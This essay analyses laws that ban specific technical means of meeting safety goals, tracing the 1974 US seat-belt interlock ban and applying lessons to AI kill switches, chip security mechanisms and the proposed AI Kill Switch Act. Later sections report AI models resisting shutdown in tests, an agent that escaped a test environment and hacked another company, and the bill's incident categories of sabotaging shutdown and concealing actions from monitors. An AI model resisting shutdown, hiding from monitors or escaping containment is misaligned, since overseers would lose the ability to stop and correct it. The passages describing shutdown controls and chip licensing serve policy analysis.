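# Legislative bans on particular technical means of compliance for AI systems

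## What it means to ban one way of complying with a safety rule

Laws on AI safety mostly require things, such as tests, incident reports or the ability to switch a system off. A less familiar approach is to set a safety goal and rule out one technical way of reaching it. Two measures before the US Congress in 2026 show the contrast. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would require developers of the most powerful AI models to be able to shut those models down. The Chip Security Act, which targets the smuggling of advanced AI chips, contains a clause under which nothing in the act directs the government to require a kill switch in a chip. The clause appears in the House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), Representative Bill Huizenga's June proposal to add the act to the annual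 defense bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had approved the addition, although the final text had not yet been released.

These two provisions conflict less than they seem to. A developer usually runs its model on computers that it owns or rents, so shutting the model down stops its own service. A chip belongs to whoever bought it, and a remote switch inside it would be a kill switch, a mechanism that lets someone other than the user disable a device or system remotely. Despite the title of their bill, Lieu and Moran want something better described as a shutdown capability, meaning a developer's own technical ability to slow, suspend or stop a model it operates.

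A full ban on a means of compliance is a statutory provision that stops an authority from requiring, or a firm from using, a named mechanism to meet a safety objective. The chip clause is a weak form of this ban.

### Objective, requirement and means

A city's safety objective might be that no tenant falls ill from the cold. To achieve it, the council could require landlords to keep every bedroom at 18 degrees or more through the winter. A landlord can meet this requirement with a gas boiler, a heat pump or electric radiators, each of which is a means of compliance.

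The Chip Security Act divides in the same way. Its objective, as the House Foreign Affairs Committee put it in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), is to prevent the smuggling of advanced AI chips to foreign adversaries. It requires exported chips to be secured by a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably verify whether anyone has illegally diverted them. The House amendment then lists acceptable means: a periodic audit or inventory at the customer's site; a periodic attestation, by a US-headquartered company or another entity that the Secretary of Commerce finds reliable, that all the chips are accounted for; and a location check in which the chip exchanges signals with a trusted server. The Secretary may also accept other methods that give significant confidence. The term "chip security mechanism" therefore covers a warehouse inspection using a list of serial numbers,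 which doesn't require adding anything to the chip.

The AI Kill Switch Act specifies what developers would have to be able to do but leaves the means almost entirely open. Ted Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), said the bill aims to keep the technology from causing catastrophic harm. The House bill would require developers to maintain "a technical capability" to stop inference (the running of a trained model to produce output), cut off users or suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security would publish standards for shutting a model down, but these would be voluntary.

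Whether a requirement counts as a means depends on how the objective is defined. The Lieu and Moran bill requires the ability to shut a model down. Under a broader law that only required developers to prevent catastrophic harm, that ability would be one means among several, along with limits on what the model can reach or closer human supervision. The 18-degree rule is likewise only one way of keeping tenants healthy. Drafters of a ban on a means therefore have to state the objective first. Otherwise supporters can describe the ban as an engineering detail while opponents describe it as the end of the safety rule, and the text would support both readings.

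### Performance standards and design standards

The 18-degree rule is a performance standard, which sets the required result and leaves the method open. If the council had required every landlord to install a certain type of gas boiler, that would have been a design standard, which prescribes the method or device.

Under the temperature rule, a landlord can choose the cheapest method and switch when a better one comes along, but an inspector has to measure the temperature in January. The boiler rule is easy to check in any month, but a landlord can obey it and still leave the tenants cold by installing the boiler and never turning it on.

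In practice there is no sharp line between performance standards and design standards. In *Wood v. General Motors Corp.* (1988), the court remarked that a performance standard requiring that a driver be able to see in the dark differs little from a design standard requiring that the car have lights. The AI Kill Switch Act falls between the two, because it requires a developer to have a shutdown control but lets the developer choose how to build it.

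Official policy in the United States generally favors performance standards where there is a choice. The White House's *Executive Order #12866*, signed by President Clinton in 1993, governs how federal agencies write rules. Section 1(b)(8) requires each agency to assess alternative forms of regulation and, to the extent feasible, to "specify performance objectives, rather than specifying the behavior or manner of compliance" that regulated parties must adopt. Later administrations of both parties kept the order, as the Cato Institute noted in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*. In February 2025, a further order rewrote the definition of "agency" (Federal Register, 2025), but the sentence on performance objectives is unchanged in the consolidated text, *EO12866 amended by EO14215*.

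The principles in the White House order apply only to the extent that the law permits, so an agency must still prescribe a device where a statute requires one. The order does not bind Congress. It exempts rules on military and foreign affairs functions, but not rules on the import or export of non-defense goods, so a Commerce Department rule on exported commercial AI chips would ordinarily fall under the order.

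Trade law contains much the same preference. Article 2.8 of the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* requires members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), wherever appropriate, to base technical regulations on product requirements "in terms of performance rather than design or descriptive characteristics". Technical regulations are binding rules on a product's characteristics, such as its size, shape, design, functions and performance (WTO, 2017). Article 2.4 of the 1979 code on standards, which predates the WTO, has nearly identical wording (*Multilateral Agreements resulting from the trade negotiations of 1973-1979*).

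The trade negotiators were concerned that a design rule written around a domestic manufacturer's product could shut out a foreign product that works just as well. Article 2.2 of the WTO agreement therefore forbids technical regulations that restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate objective, and it lists national security as one such objective. The agreement covers products, which plainly include chips but probably don't include a model that a company runs on its own servers and sells access to.

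Neither text forbids design standards. The qualifiers "to the extent feasible" and "wherever appropriate" allow an authority to prescribe a device when the result is hard to specify or to measure in time. This is often true of safety rules for AI. An emergency is too late to find out whether a developer can stop a misbehaving model, so a regulator may reasonably prefer to see a particular control in place beforehand.

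### How a ban on a means differs from both

Suppose the council keeps its 18-degree rule and the state legislature then adds that no council may require a gas boiler. The new provision stops councils from making one method compulsory but otherwise leaves the choice of method with whoever had it before. It is not a performance standard, because it sets no temperature, and it does not prescribe any equipment.

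Like a performance standard, such a ban leaves several ways to comply. But to write it, the legislature has to pick out a particular device, describe it accurately and make a technical judgment about it, as the author of a design standard does. It has to judge that the objective can be met without the device, or that the device does enough harm to justify doing without it. If that judgment is wrong, a ban leaves less room to correct it than the executive order does. An agency that follows the order starts from the result and can still prescribe a device if nothing else works, whereas a ban rules out the device it names even if every alternative later fails.

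Legislatures tend to write such provisions about mechanisms that somebody has seriously proposed. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, an earlier version of the Chip Security Act would have required the Commerce Department to assess whether chips needed further mechanisms, including a kill switch. The clause in the June amendment responds to that possibility.

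### Banning a requirement, banning a use, banning a practice

"Banning kill switches" can mean different things. The table applies five forms of rule to the same device. The examples are invented, though the last resembles a real bill.

| Form of rule | Example | Who must obey | May a chip designer build in a kill switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance standard | A smuggled chip must be useless to the smuggler | The designer | Yes, or it may use another method |
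| Design standard | Every exported chip must contain a kill switch | The designer | It must |
| Ban on requiring | The Commerce Department may not require a kill switch | The department | Yes, if it chooses |
| Ban on using | Nobody may sell a chip that contains a kill switch | The designer and sellers | No |
| Ban on the conduct itself | Nobody may sell advanced chips to China | Sellers | The rule does not touch the question |

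Whether a law should only stop the government from requiring a device or ban its use altogether should depend on the objection to the device. If the worry is that hackers could find the switch and use it, only a ban on use removes the weakness, which is the same whether the government required the switch or the manufacturer chose to add it. If the worry is that officials would write an immature technology into law, a ban on requiring it is enough, and a ban on use would itself interfere with engineering for no reason.

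Firms do adopt mechanisms that no law requires. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies which chips they have and where, as CBS News reported in *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The tool dates from 2025 and already covered more than 100,000 data-center processors. It is not a kill switch, but if a ban bound only the government, a chip designer could introduce a kill switch in the same way. Nvidia's step was legally voluntary, though the company was under pressure because its chief executive was due before a Senate committee that Thursday. The cloud providers' use of the tool was not voluntary. A ban on government requirements protects the manufacturer but not a customer whose supplier makes the mechanism a condition of sale.

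A government can also encourage a mechanism without requiring it. The House amendment would have the Commerce Department develop incentives for chip security mechanisms and recommend possible changes to export controls that would allow more flexibility in where chips with those mechanisms can go. An agency barred from requiring kill switches could try something similar, such as issuing licenses faster for chips that have one. Whether that counts as a requirement would depend on the wording of the ban.

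Some laws ban a practice itself rather than one means of meeting a safety duty. The AI Overwatch Act, which is joining the same defense bill, is meant to block sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, Eastland reported. Its sponsors object to the sale itself. The distinction can be finer for AI systems. A law that forbade the police to run face recognition on crowds would ban a practice. A law that required stadiums to keep out people with a record of violence there, but barred any authority from making them use face recognition to do it, would ban a means. The test is whether removing the prohibition leaves a safety duty that the forbidden technology would have helped to fulfill. In the stadium example, the duty to keep out people with a record of violence would remain.

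### Who can be bound

A ban on requiring a mechanism binds only the public authorities it covers. The clause in the Chip Security Act concerns the Secretary of Commerce, and a provision that names one federal official leaves other agencies and the states as free as they were before. Congress can reach the states through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, and a state legislature can bind its own agencies and cities. The WTO agreement binds national governments, which must also take what reasonable measures they can to make local governments and non-governmental bodies comply. A ban on using a mechanism binds firms and sometimes individuals. An ordinary statute does not bind the legislature that passed it. In 1974, for example, Congress banned the government from requiring seat-belt interlocks, which prevent a car from starting until the belt is fastened, and in 2012 it narrowed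 the ban.

Bans also vary in strength. A flat prohibition ("the Secretary may not require") is the strongest form. A rule of construction only rules out certain interpretations of a statute, which is why the chip clause counts as a weak ban. A funding bar is a clause in a spending law that forbids an agency from spending money on a stated activity, usually for one year. The opposite of these is a mandate, a legal requirement to build in or use a named mechanism.

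The mechanisms differ in how far they intrude on the user. Location verification checks where a chip is and does not affect how it works. Workload monitoring checks what computation a chip or cloud account is running, so it reveals information about the user's business. Geofencing lets a device work only in permitted places, and a kill switch can stop it anywhere. Outside chips, the usual dispute is over general monitoring, which means watching all users' content or activity rather than searching for one specified item or person.

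Anyone who drafts or judges a ban of this kind has to establish what the disputed mechanism would do, decide whether a ban is warranted, and then choose the operative words and define the mechanism. They then have to check what remains of the safety objective and provide for enforcement and revision. The seat-belt interlock is a good place to start because its history is complete. A federal agency's safety standard put the device into new cars, Congress responded with a ban, and decades later Congress reconsidered.

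## A completed case: the United States ban on seat-belt interlocks

Most Americans in the early 1970s had seat belts in their cars but did not wear them. Among drivers of 1968 to 1971 models, 9 to 16 percent wore only a lap belt and 1 to 6 percent wore both a lap and a shoulder belt, according to the National Academies. *Safety Belt Interlock System* (Westefeld and Phillips, 1975), a survey for the US Department of Transportation, cited an estimate that belts could have prevented 10,000 to 15,000 of the 57,000 traffic deaths in 1972.

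Persuasion had done little to increase seat-belt use. In *Safety Sells*, a history of airbag regulation, Albaum (2005) describes a trial in which half of 13,000 cable subscribers in one city saw frequent prime-time messages about belts. Their belt use did not differ significantly from that of the other half. From January 1972, many new cars had a light and buzzer that came on for a minute if the driver set off unbelted. Observers found 18 percent of drivers wearing belts in cars with the buzzer and 16 percent in cars without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

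### A compromise the carmakers had argued against

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes federal car safety standards, preferred passive restraints. These protect occupants without any action on their part, and at the time they were mostly airbags. Nearly all the American carmakers went to court to stop NHTSA from requiring them. Under the rules for model years 1974 and 1975, a carmaker could install either passive restraints or belts with an interlock. Representative John Moss later told the House that the interlock option resulted from White House intervention after President Nixon met Henry Ford in 1971.

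General Motors, Chrysler, American Motors and Fiat asked NHTSA to drop the interlock before it reached showrooms, because they expected it to be unreliable and to annoy their customers. NHTSA replied that these worries were speculative and that quality control was the carmakers' job. The industry still chose interlocks, according to a timeline from LSU Law. General Motors planned airbags for only 50,000 cars of model year 1974. The reason was probably cost, since the carmakers estimated the price of airbags at $200 to $300 a car and cars already had belts.

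NHTSA had little evidence about how drivers would react to interlocks when it issued the rule. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) found only one study that the agency had funded beforehand, and it used rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 23 percent of trips in cars with no reminder, on about 50 percent in cars with one of two buzzer systems, and on 56 percent in cars with an interlock. The difference between buzzers and interlock was not statistically significant. A third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system if it were in their own car, and many owners later did disconnect their interlocks.

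### How the interlock worked

The interlock allowed the starter motor to turn only if each person in an outer front seat sat down and then latched the belt or pulled it more than four inches out of its stowed position. A sensor in the seat detected the person, and a logic circuit checked that the steps happened in the right order. If they did not, a light and buzzer came on. A warning also sounded if someone unbuckled during the trip.

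The order mattered because owners of 1972 and 1973 cars had learned to silence the earlier buzzer permanently by buckling the belt behind the seat or tying a knot in it. The new circuit required the belt to be moved again on every trip, but owners soon got around this too by unplugging the seat sensor, hooking the belt to the door handle, or starting the engine without sitting down.

### Belt use in interlock cars

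Westefeld and Phillips organized the largest count. Observers in 19 cities looked into cars stopped at intersections and recorded whether the people in front wore belts, along with the license number, which state motor-vehicle departments used to confirm the model year. The 1975 report covers 29,751 verified observations of 1974 cars and 8,276 of 1973 cars. In February 1974, 64 percent of front-seat occupants in the 1974 cars wore both lap and shoulder belts, compared with 3 percent in the 1973 cars. *Safety Belt Interlock System Usage Survey* (Westefeld and Phillips, 1976), which continued the count, reports that by June 1975 the figure had fallen to 35 percent for 1974 cars and was still 3 percent for 1973 cars.

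This comparison overstates the interlock's effect because the 1974 cars also had a new one-piece belt, so anyone who fastened the lap part normally wore the shoulder part as well. A fairer comparison counts everyone who wore at least a lap belt. By that measure, belt use in February 1974 was 76 percent in the 1974 cars and 27 percent in the comparison cars. By June 1975 the rates were 43 and 20 percent, so the gap had fallen from 49 percentage points to 23 in sixteen months.

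A separate study, Robertson's *Safety belt use in automobiles with starter-interlock and buzzer-light reminder systems* (1975), found an effect of similar size from observations at 138 sites in six metropolitan areas. In that study, the Transportation Research Board reports, 59 percent of drivers in 1974 interlock cars wore some belt, compared with 28 percent in 1973 cars with the buzzer. In 1972 cars the buzzer again made almost no difference, at 25 percent with it and 23 percent without.

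Telephone interviews with 2,226 drivers of 1974 cars help explain the decline. A third of them told Westefeld and Phillips that someone had disabled the interlock, and another 13 percent said they got around it at least some of the time. Only 31 percent called the shoulder belt comfortable. The interlock had malfunctioned in 19 percent of the cars, most often by preventing the engine from starting after the driver had buckled up, and about half of those drivers had not been able to get it fixed. Some of the hostility was therefore a response to bad engineering and uncomfortable belts, and a better device might not have provoked it.

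### From irritation to a ban

By mid-October 1973, a few weeks into the model year, NHTSA had received more than 400 letters about the interlock and estimated that over 98 percent were hostile. Congress received far more. According to the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, members got more letters about the interlock than about the "Saturday Night Massacre", when Nixon had the Watergate special prosecutor fired (Roos, 2020, *When New Seat Belt Laws Drew Fire as a Violation*).

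On August 12, 1974, Representative Louis Wyman proposed an amendment in the House to end the interlock requirement and allow only warning lights. Members told stories of stranded motorists and spoke about individual liberty, and the amendment passed 339 to 49. The amendment would also have stopped NHTSA from making airbags compulsory, which few members seemed to realize, according to TIME's *SAFETY*. The Senate voted 64 to 21 for a similar proposal in September, and negotiators from the two chambers settled the final text.

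The executive branch accepted the bill without enthusiasm. The White House's *Enrolled Bill S. 355 Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974* (1974), a file of advice to President Ford, contains a letter in which the National Transportation Safety Board regretted the "loss of safety benefit" from the restraint provisions but did not oppose the bill as a whole. The Department of Transportation called those provisions "the most favorable compromise that was attainable". Ford signed the bill on October 27 and, in his *Statement on Signing the Motor Vehicle and School bus Safety Amendments* (1974), urged Americans to "buckle up for safety".

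The obvious alternative to the interlock was a law requiring people to wear belts. The Australian state of Victoria had introduced one in 1970, and belt use in its metropolitan areas rose to 75 percent. Congress had encouraged American states to pass such laws mainly by offering extra highway-safety money to those that did. Albaum notes that Congress withdrew the offer later in 1974, within a few months of abandoning the interlock.

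### The words of 1974 and 2012

Under the October 1974 act of the U.S. Congress, no federal motor vehicle safety standard could "have the effect of requiring" an interlock or a continuous buzzer, or "provide that a manufacturer is permitted to comply with such standard by means of" either device. The act defined a continuous buzzer as any buzzer except one that sounded only in the first eight seconds after the driver turned the key. It defined an interlock as any system designed to prevent a car from starting or operating while an occupant was unbelted, which does not include an interlock that checks the driver for alcohol.

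People often quote the ban as saying that a standard may not "require or allow" compliance by interlock. The phrase means much the same as the original wording, but it dates from 1994, when Congress restated the transportation laws in more modern language. It stayed in the United States Code until 2012.

Both versions restricted only NHTSA. A carmaker could still sell a car with an interlock or a continuous buzzer if the car met the standard in some other way, but the device did not count toward compliance, and few companies were probably eager to install one after 1974. The same act made it illegal for dealers and repair shops to disable required safety equipment, but it exempted interlocks and continuous buzzers, so owners could ask a dealer to disconnect them.

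In 2012 Congress shortened the provision, effective October 1, but kept the ban on requiring interlocks. Section 30124 of title 49, as it appears in the United States Code's *Nonuse of safety belts* (2013), now provides that a standard "may not require a manufacturer to comply with the standard by using" an interlock. Congress removed the words "or allow", so NHTSA could write a standard in which an interlock was one acceptable option. It also removed the words about buzzers, so NHTSA could require a warning of any length.

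### Reminders after the ban

To comply with the 1974 act, NHTSA wrote a much weaker standard. From February 1975, new cars needed a light that came on for four to eight seconds whether or not anyone had buckled up, and a buzzer that sounded for the same length of time if the driver had not. The Transportation Research Board found no scientific basis for that duration. It also describes a test with 818 rental cars in Phoenix, in which 13.1 percent of drivers with the new warning wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8 percent of drivers with no warning.

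The rules changed partway through model year 1975, creating an accidental experiment. Early cars had the interlock and late ones had the short warning. Briefly in between, dealers received cars in which the manufacturer had disconnected the interlock but kept the continuous light and buzzer, along with the circuit that checked the order of sitting and buckling. Westefeld and Phillips interviewed 3,153 owners or drivers of 1975 cars and compared some of their answers with roadside observations.

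| System in the car when new | Said they wore a belt | Seen wearing a belt (smaller matched group) | Said the system was still intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous light and buzzer | 70% | 65% | 80% |
| Interlock | 50% | 50% | 52% |
| Light and buzzer for 4 to 8 seconds | 33% | 44% | 96% |
| No warning system | 24% | 31% | – |

The continuous buzzer did better than the interlock, apparently because fewer owners got rid of it. The group was small, with 326 interviews and 137 matched observations, and the owners had had their cars for less than ten months on average, so some of the advantage might have faded later. Still, the 1974 act ruled out the buzzer along with the interlock, which had caused most of the trouble.

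The act restricted buzzers but not lights. After the Phoenix test, the researchers recommended adding a circuit to check the order of events and a light that stayed on until the driver buckled up. Both would have been legal, but NHTSA kept the short warning, which was still the federal requirement when the Transportation Research Board reviewed the subject in 2004.

Belt use fell with each model year from 1974 to 1977. In 1977 federal observers watched about 54,000 drivers in 11 cities and found that 29.2 percent of those in 1974 models wore belts, compared with 24.2 percent in 1975 models, 21.1 percent in 1976 models and 19.8 percent in 1977 models, according to Automotive Fleet's *Seat Belt Usage Down* (1977). The government blamed awkward belt design for part of the decline.

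Researchers have since tested a milder form of interlock. The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* describes a device that lets the engine start but keeps the car out of gear until the occupants buckle up. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, tested it with 32 volunteers who had recently received tickets for not wearing a belt. The institute concluded that such devices could raise belt use, though such a small trial of volunteers cannot show how the public would receive a mandate.

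NHTSA took more than a decade to use its new freedom over warnings. It proposed a stronger standard in 2023 and issued the rule in January 2025. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (NHTSA, 2025) strengthens the driver's warning, extends it to the front passenger and adds a warning for rear seats. In April 2026 the agency delayed the compliance dates and made technical clarifications, but rejected the other changes petitioners had requested (NHTSA, 2026). One disputed point was how long the first phase of the front-seat sound must last (NHTSA, 2026).

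### Airbags and the State Farm decision

The 1974 act also affected airbags. NHTSA could require them only after a public hearing, and Congress then had 60 days to reject the rule by a vote of both chambers. The Ford administration shelved the passive-restraint requirement. The Carter administration revived it in 1977 for cars of model year 1982, and Congress let it stand. In 1981, under President Reagan, NHTSA withdrew it. By then, carmakers planned to comply mainly by installing automatic belts, which wrap around the occupant when the door closes. Because most of these belts would be easy to detach, NHTSA argued that it could no longer predict a significant safety benefit.

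Insurers sued, and in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983) the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously found the withdrawal arbitrary. The Court reasoned that if detachable belts were the problem, NHTSA should at least have considered requiring airbags. A narrower majority also faulted the agency's treatment of the belts, reasoning that an automatic belt, unlike a manual one, protects people who do nothing.

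As background, the Court recounted how unpopular the interlock had been and how Congress responded, according to Case Briefs Co's *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co*. Congress had removed one means of compliance but left in place NHTSA's general duty to protect occupants, so despite the backlash the agency still needed reasons for abandoning the means that remained. For anyone drafting such a ban, the case suggests that a court can hold a regulator to a safety objective after the legislature has removed one way of meeting it. This works only if the underlying statute states that objective as a duty.

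After the decision, Secretary of Transportation Elizabeth Dole ordered a four-year phase-in of airbags or automatic belts starting in September 1986, according to a U.S. Department of Justice brief. She offered to drop the requirement if states covering two-thirds of the population passed adequate belt laws by April 1989. Carmakers lobbied hard for those laws, but the states missed the threshold, so the country ended up with both airbags and belt laws. By 2002, belt use had reached 75 percent.

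### How much harm the ban did

Much of the interlock's effect had disappeared before Congress acted. The share of people in 1974 cars wearing both belts fell from 64 percent in February 1974 to 44 percent in July, before either chamber had voted. It was 41 percent in October, when President Ford signed the act, and 35 percent the following June. Of the 29-point decline, 23 points came while the requirement was still in force. Drivers caused most of the decline themselves, without breaking any federal rule. NHTSA confirmed in a letter to Senator Thomas Eagleton that it had never regulated disconnection.

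Even when half of owners disable an interlock, it still gets some people to wear belts. In the 1977 count, belt use was about nine percentage points higher in 1974 models than in 1977 models. If universal belt use could have prevented another 10,000 to 15,000 deaths a year when about a fifth of people wore belts, each extra percentage point across all cars would have saved roughly 125 to 190 lives a year. Nine points would have saved roughly 1,100 to 1,700 a year once interlock cars had replaced all the others. This crude estimate assumes the interlock caused the whole gap, although belt design had also changed. Replacing every car would also have taken until well into the 1980s, when state belt laws began to raise belt use more effectively.

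Other evidence suggests that the ban had a smaller effect. By June 1975, people in 1975 Ford and General Motors cars built with an interlock were not significantly more likely to wear a belt than people in those built with the short warning. Robertson, in *Automobile Seat Belt Use After the Interlock*, called the gains in belt use in 1974 to 1976 models "extremely modest" compared with what automatic protection and belt laws could achieve. NHTSA had also always meant the interlock to be temporary. In March 1974 it proposed to keep the option only until model year 1977, so on that timetable the ban ended interlocks less than two years early.

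The ban on continuous buzzers probably did more harm than the ban on interlocks. The buzzer raised belt use more in the 1975 cars, and owners tolerated it better. However, NHTSA had meant both reminders and interlocks only as stopgaps until passive restraints arrived. NHTSA is also partly to blame, because it could have required a continuous light and did not.

The reaction to the interlock may have done the most harm by delaying airbags. Albaum argues that it "would cast a shadow over airbag regulation efforts for the next ten years". One NHTSA analyst estimated in 1971 that the passive-restraint standard would save 5,700 lives a year, so even a short delay mattered. Albaum was an executive at an insurance company that campaigned for airbags, and carmakers had been fighting the standard since before the first interlock was sold. But NHTSA did use the interlock debate as a reason to postpone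 its decision in 1974. In a national survey four years later, the public favored automatic protection over interlocks or compulsory belt use by two to one, so people who hated being forced to buckle up did not necessarily object to airbags.

### What carries over to AI

Drivers had to deal with the interlock every time they started the car, whereas the owner of a chip with a kill switch might not notice it until somebody used it. Pressure to ban kill switches is therefore likely to come from chipmakers, foreign customers and security specialists who predict harm, and Congress will not have a year of constituents' letters to check those predictions against. Monitoring what people type into a chatbot is more like the interlock, because users can learn of it and resent it, particularly if it interrupts them when they have done nothing wrong.

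The problem of owners disabling devices also applies to AI chips. A third of drivers disabled a device meant to protect them, for comfort and convenience, whereas a chip smuggler stands to make a great deal of money by disabling a kill switch. But a mechanism deep inside a chip may be much harder to reach than a plug under a car seat. A fair comparison between a ban and a mandate has to count the devices that would still work after a year or two, and nobody has that number for chips.

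Congress in 1974 also had a proven alternative to the interlock, though it neglected to use it. Every new car already had seat belts, and Victoria had shown that a fine could get people to wear them. The Chip Security Act's audits, attestations and location checks are plausible substitutes for a kill switch, but they have no comparable record against smuggling. They would not replace a kill switch for stopping a dangerous model already running on someone else's hardware.

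Finally, anyone could measure belt use by watching cars at a traffic light, and Congress still took 38 years to loosen the ban. The effects of banning an AI mechanism could be harder to measure, because smuggled chips are hidden and a catastrophe that a shutdown mechanism might have prevented could be a single event with no earlier trend to warn of it. Legislators who ban such a mechanism would need to choose a measure, such as the share of exported chips that inspectors can locate, and start collecting data on it before the ban takes effect.

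## Establishing what a proposed requirement would make AI models and chips do

Anyone who wanted to know what a seat-belt interlock did in 1974 could sit in a new car and turn the key. The mechanisms in AI bills are harder to inspect. Some exist only as prototypes or designs on paper, and people use the name "kill switch" for several that work differently. Before deciding whether to ban one, a drafter needs a factual description of it, which comes down to five questions:

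- Who can trigger it?
- On what signal does it act?
- What stops?
- What data leaves the system?
- Can anyone undo it?

These questions are quicker to answer for the seat-belt interlock than for AI models and chips. The interlock was triggered when the driver turned the key before fastening the belt. It disabled only the starter motor, sent no data out of the car, and let the car start once the driver fastened the belt.

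### Model shutdown under the AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, H.R. 9917, on July 23, 2026. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives covers a model if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at prevailing US cloud prices. It covers a company that runs such a model or a product built on one, offers it to others as a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. The bill therefore covers a firm that makes its money hosting another developer's model, but not a new laboratory with a very expensive model and few customers. Purely personal, academic or noncommercial services are exempt. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

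Besides the basic shutdown capability, the Secretary would have to consider requiring less drastic controls, but could decide to leave them out. These include slowing the model's output, reducing its computing power, disabling a single capability, or moving operations that depend on the model to a backup system or an earlier version. The binding rule is due within 90 days of enactment, while the department has 180 days to publish its voluntary standards, so companies might have to build the controls before seeing the guidance.

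The duty to suspend accounts extends to any "use pattern" that the company or the Secretary identifies as risky. A company must be able to recognize a pattern to suspend it, so this shutdown bill also requires some monitoring.

The Secretary could order a company to act only after a "covered incident" had occurred. Any of the following would count:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the model down
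- unintended conduct by the model that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the model of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, meaning that the model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

Only the item on deaths and damage requires any harm. A model that hid one action from a monitor would qualify even if no harm resulted. If a model was not already misbehaving in one of the listed ways, credible evidence that a disaster was coming would not be enough for an order, although the gentler controls are meant for that situation.

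Before issuing an order, the Secretary would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The action ordered would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to carry it out, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check compliance by audit, inspection or telemetry (automatically collected operating data). The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in effect in the meantime, and five days without a reply would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to seek review in the federal appeals court in Washington.

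Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it. That is slow for a bill with an emergency power, since the Secretary can't respond to an incident that nobody has reported. Companies would face penalties of up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. At the $20 million maximum, a company that only just met the revenue threshold would owe a year's revenue from the model in 25 days. Minor violations and technical defects don't count if the company corrects them within 30 days of discovery.

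The definition of a covered incident leaves out anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means deliberately probing a system for weaknesses. The exclusion makes sense because testers often try to provoke the listed behavior, but it might also leave out the incident that preceded the bill. In July 2026 an autonomous agent built on OpenAI models broke out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). OpenAI described the breach as part of an internal evaluation of the models' hacking ability. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, whereas the bill covers systems offered to third parties.

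The text is less clear than that on both points. It defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which an agent attacking another company has presumably left, but it does not define "other structured testing." It also defines covered technology by cost alone, so a company that qualifies because of one product might have the same duties for an unreleased model. Adding a sentence that ends the exclusion once a model affects a system outside the test would settle the more important question.

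In late November the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted it passed before the current Congress ends in January.

### Hosted models and released weights

How much of a model's use a developer can stop depends on who holds the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A developer that hosts its own model can refuse requests from one account or from everyone, and it can shut the program down. But models have resisted shutdown in tests, as Semafor noted when the bill appeared, so a shutdown control may not work in practice.

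In June 2026, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after learning of a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The result was close to a government-ordered shutdown. Roll Call reported that the department lifted the controls later that month and Anthropic restored the models. Restoring a hosted model is evidently easy. The episode also shows that a developer can cut off a particular group of users only if it can identify them.

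Released weights are different because anyone can download a copy and run it on their own machines. The developer can close its own service and take down the download page, but it has no connection to copies that other people already hold. The AI Kill Switch Act mostly avoids this problem. A company that publishes weights without hosting the model would probably fall outside the bill, and a company that does both could comply by stopping its own service while other copies keep running. When updating the definitions, the Secretary must consider how developers make weights available, but a new definition would not give developers control over copies held by others. Stopping those copies would require stopping the computers they run on.

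### Disabling chips, expiring licenses and geofencing

A kill switch in a chip would work on whatever the chip was running, whether a dangerous model or a weather forecast. The obvious version waits for a command to stop. Researchers have given more attention to the reverse, in which the chip stops unless somebody keeps renewing its permission to run. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 proposed mechanisms, including a design by the compute security researcher James Petrie that works roughly as follows:

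1. The chip generates a random number, which its owner passes to a licensing authority.
2. The authority returns a license for a certain amount of computation, with a digital signature that covers the random number so that the license works only once.
3. The chip checks the signature against a key that the manufacturer built permanently into it.
4. The allowance counts down as the chip computes. At zero, circuits that the chip needs in order to work shut off until a new license arrives.

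Petrie proposes spreading the job over many small security blocks, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100 data-center chip, so space on the chip is not much of an obstacle.

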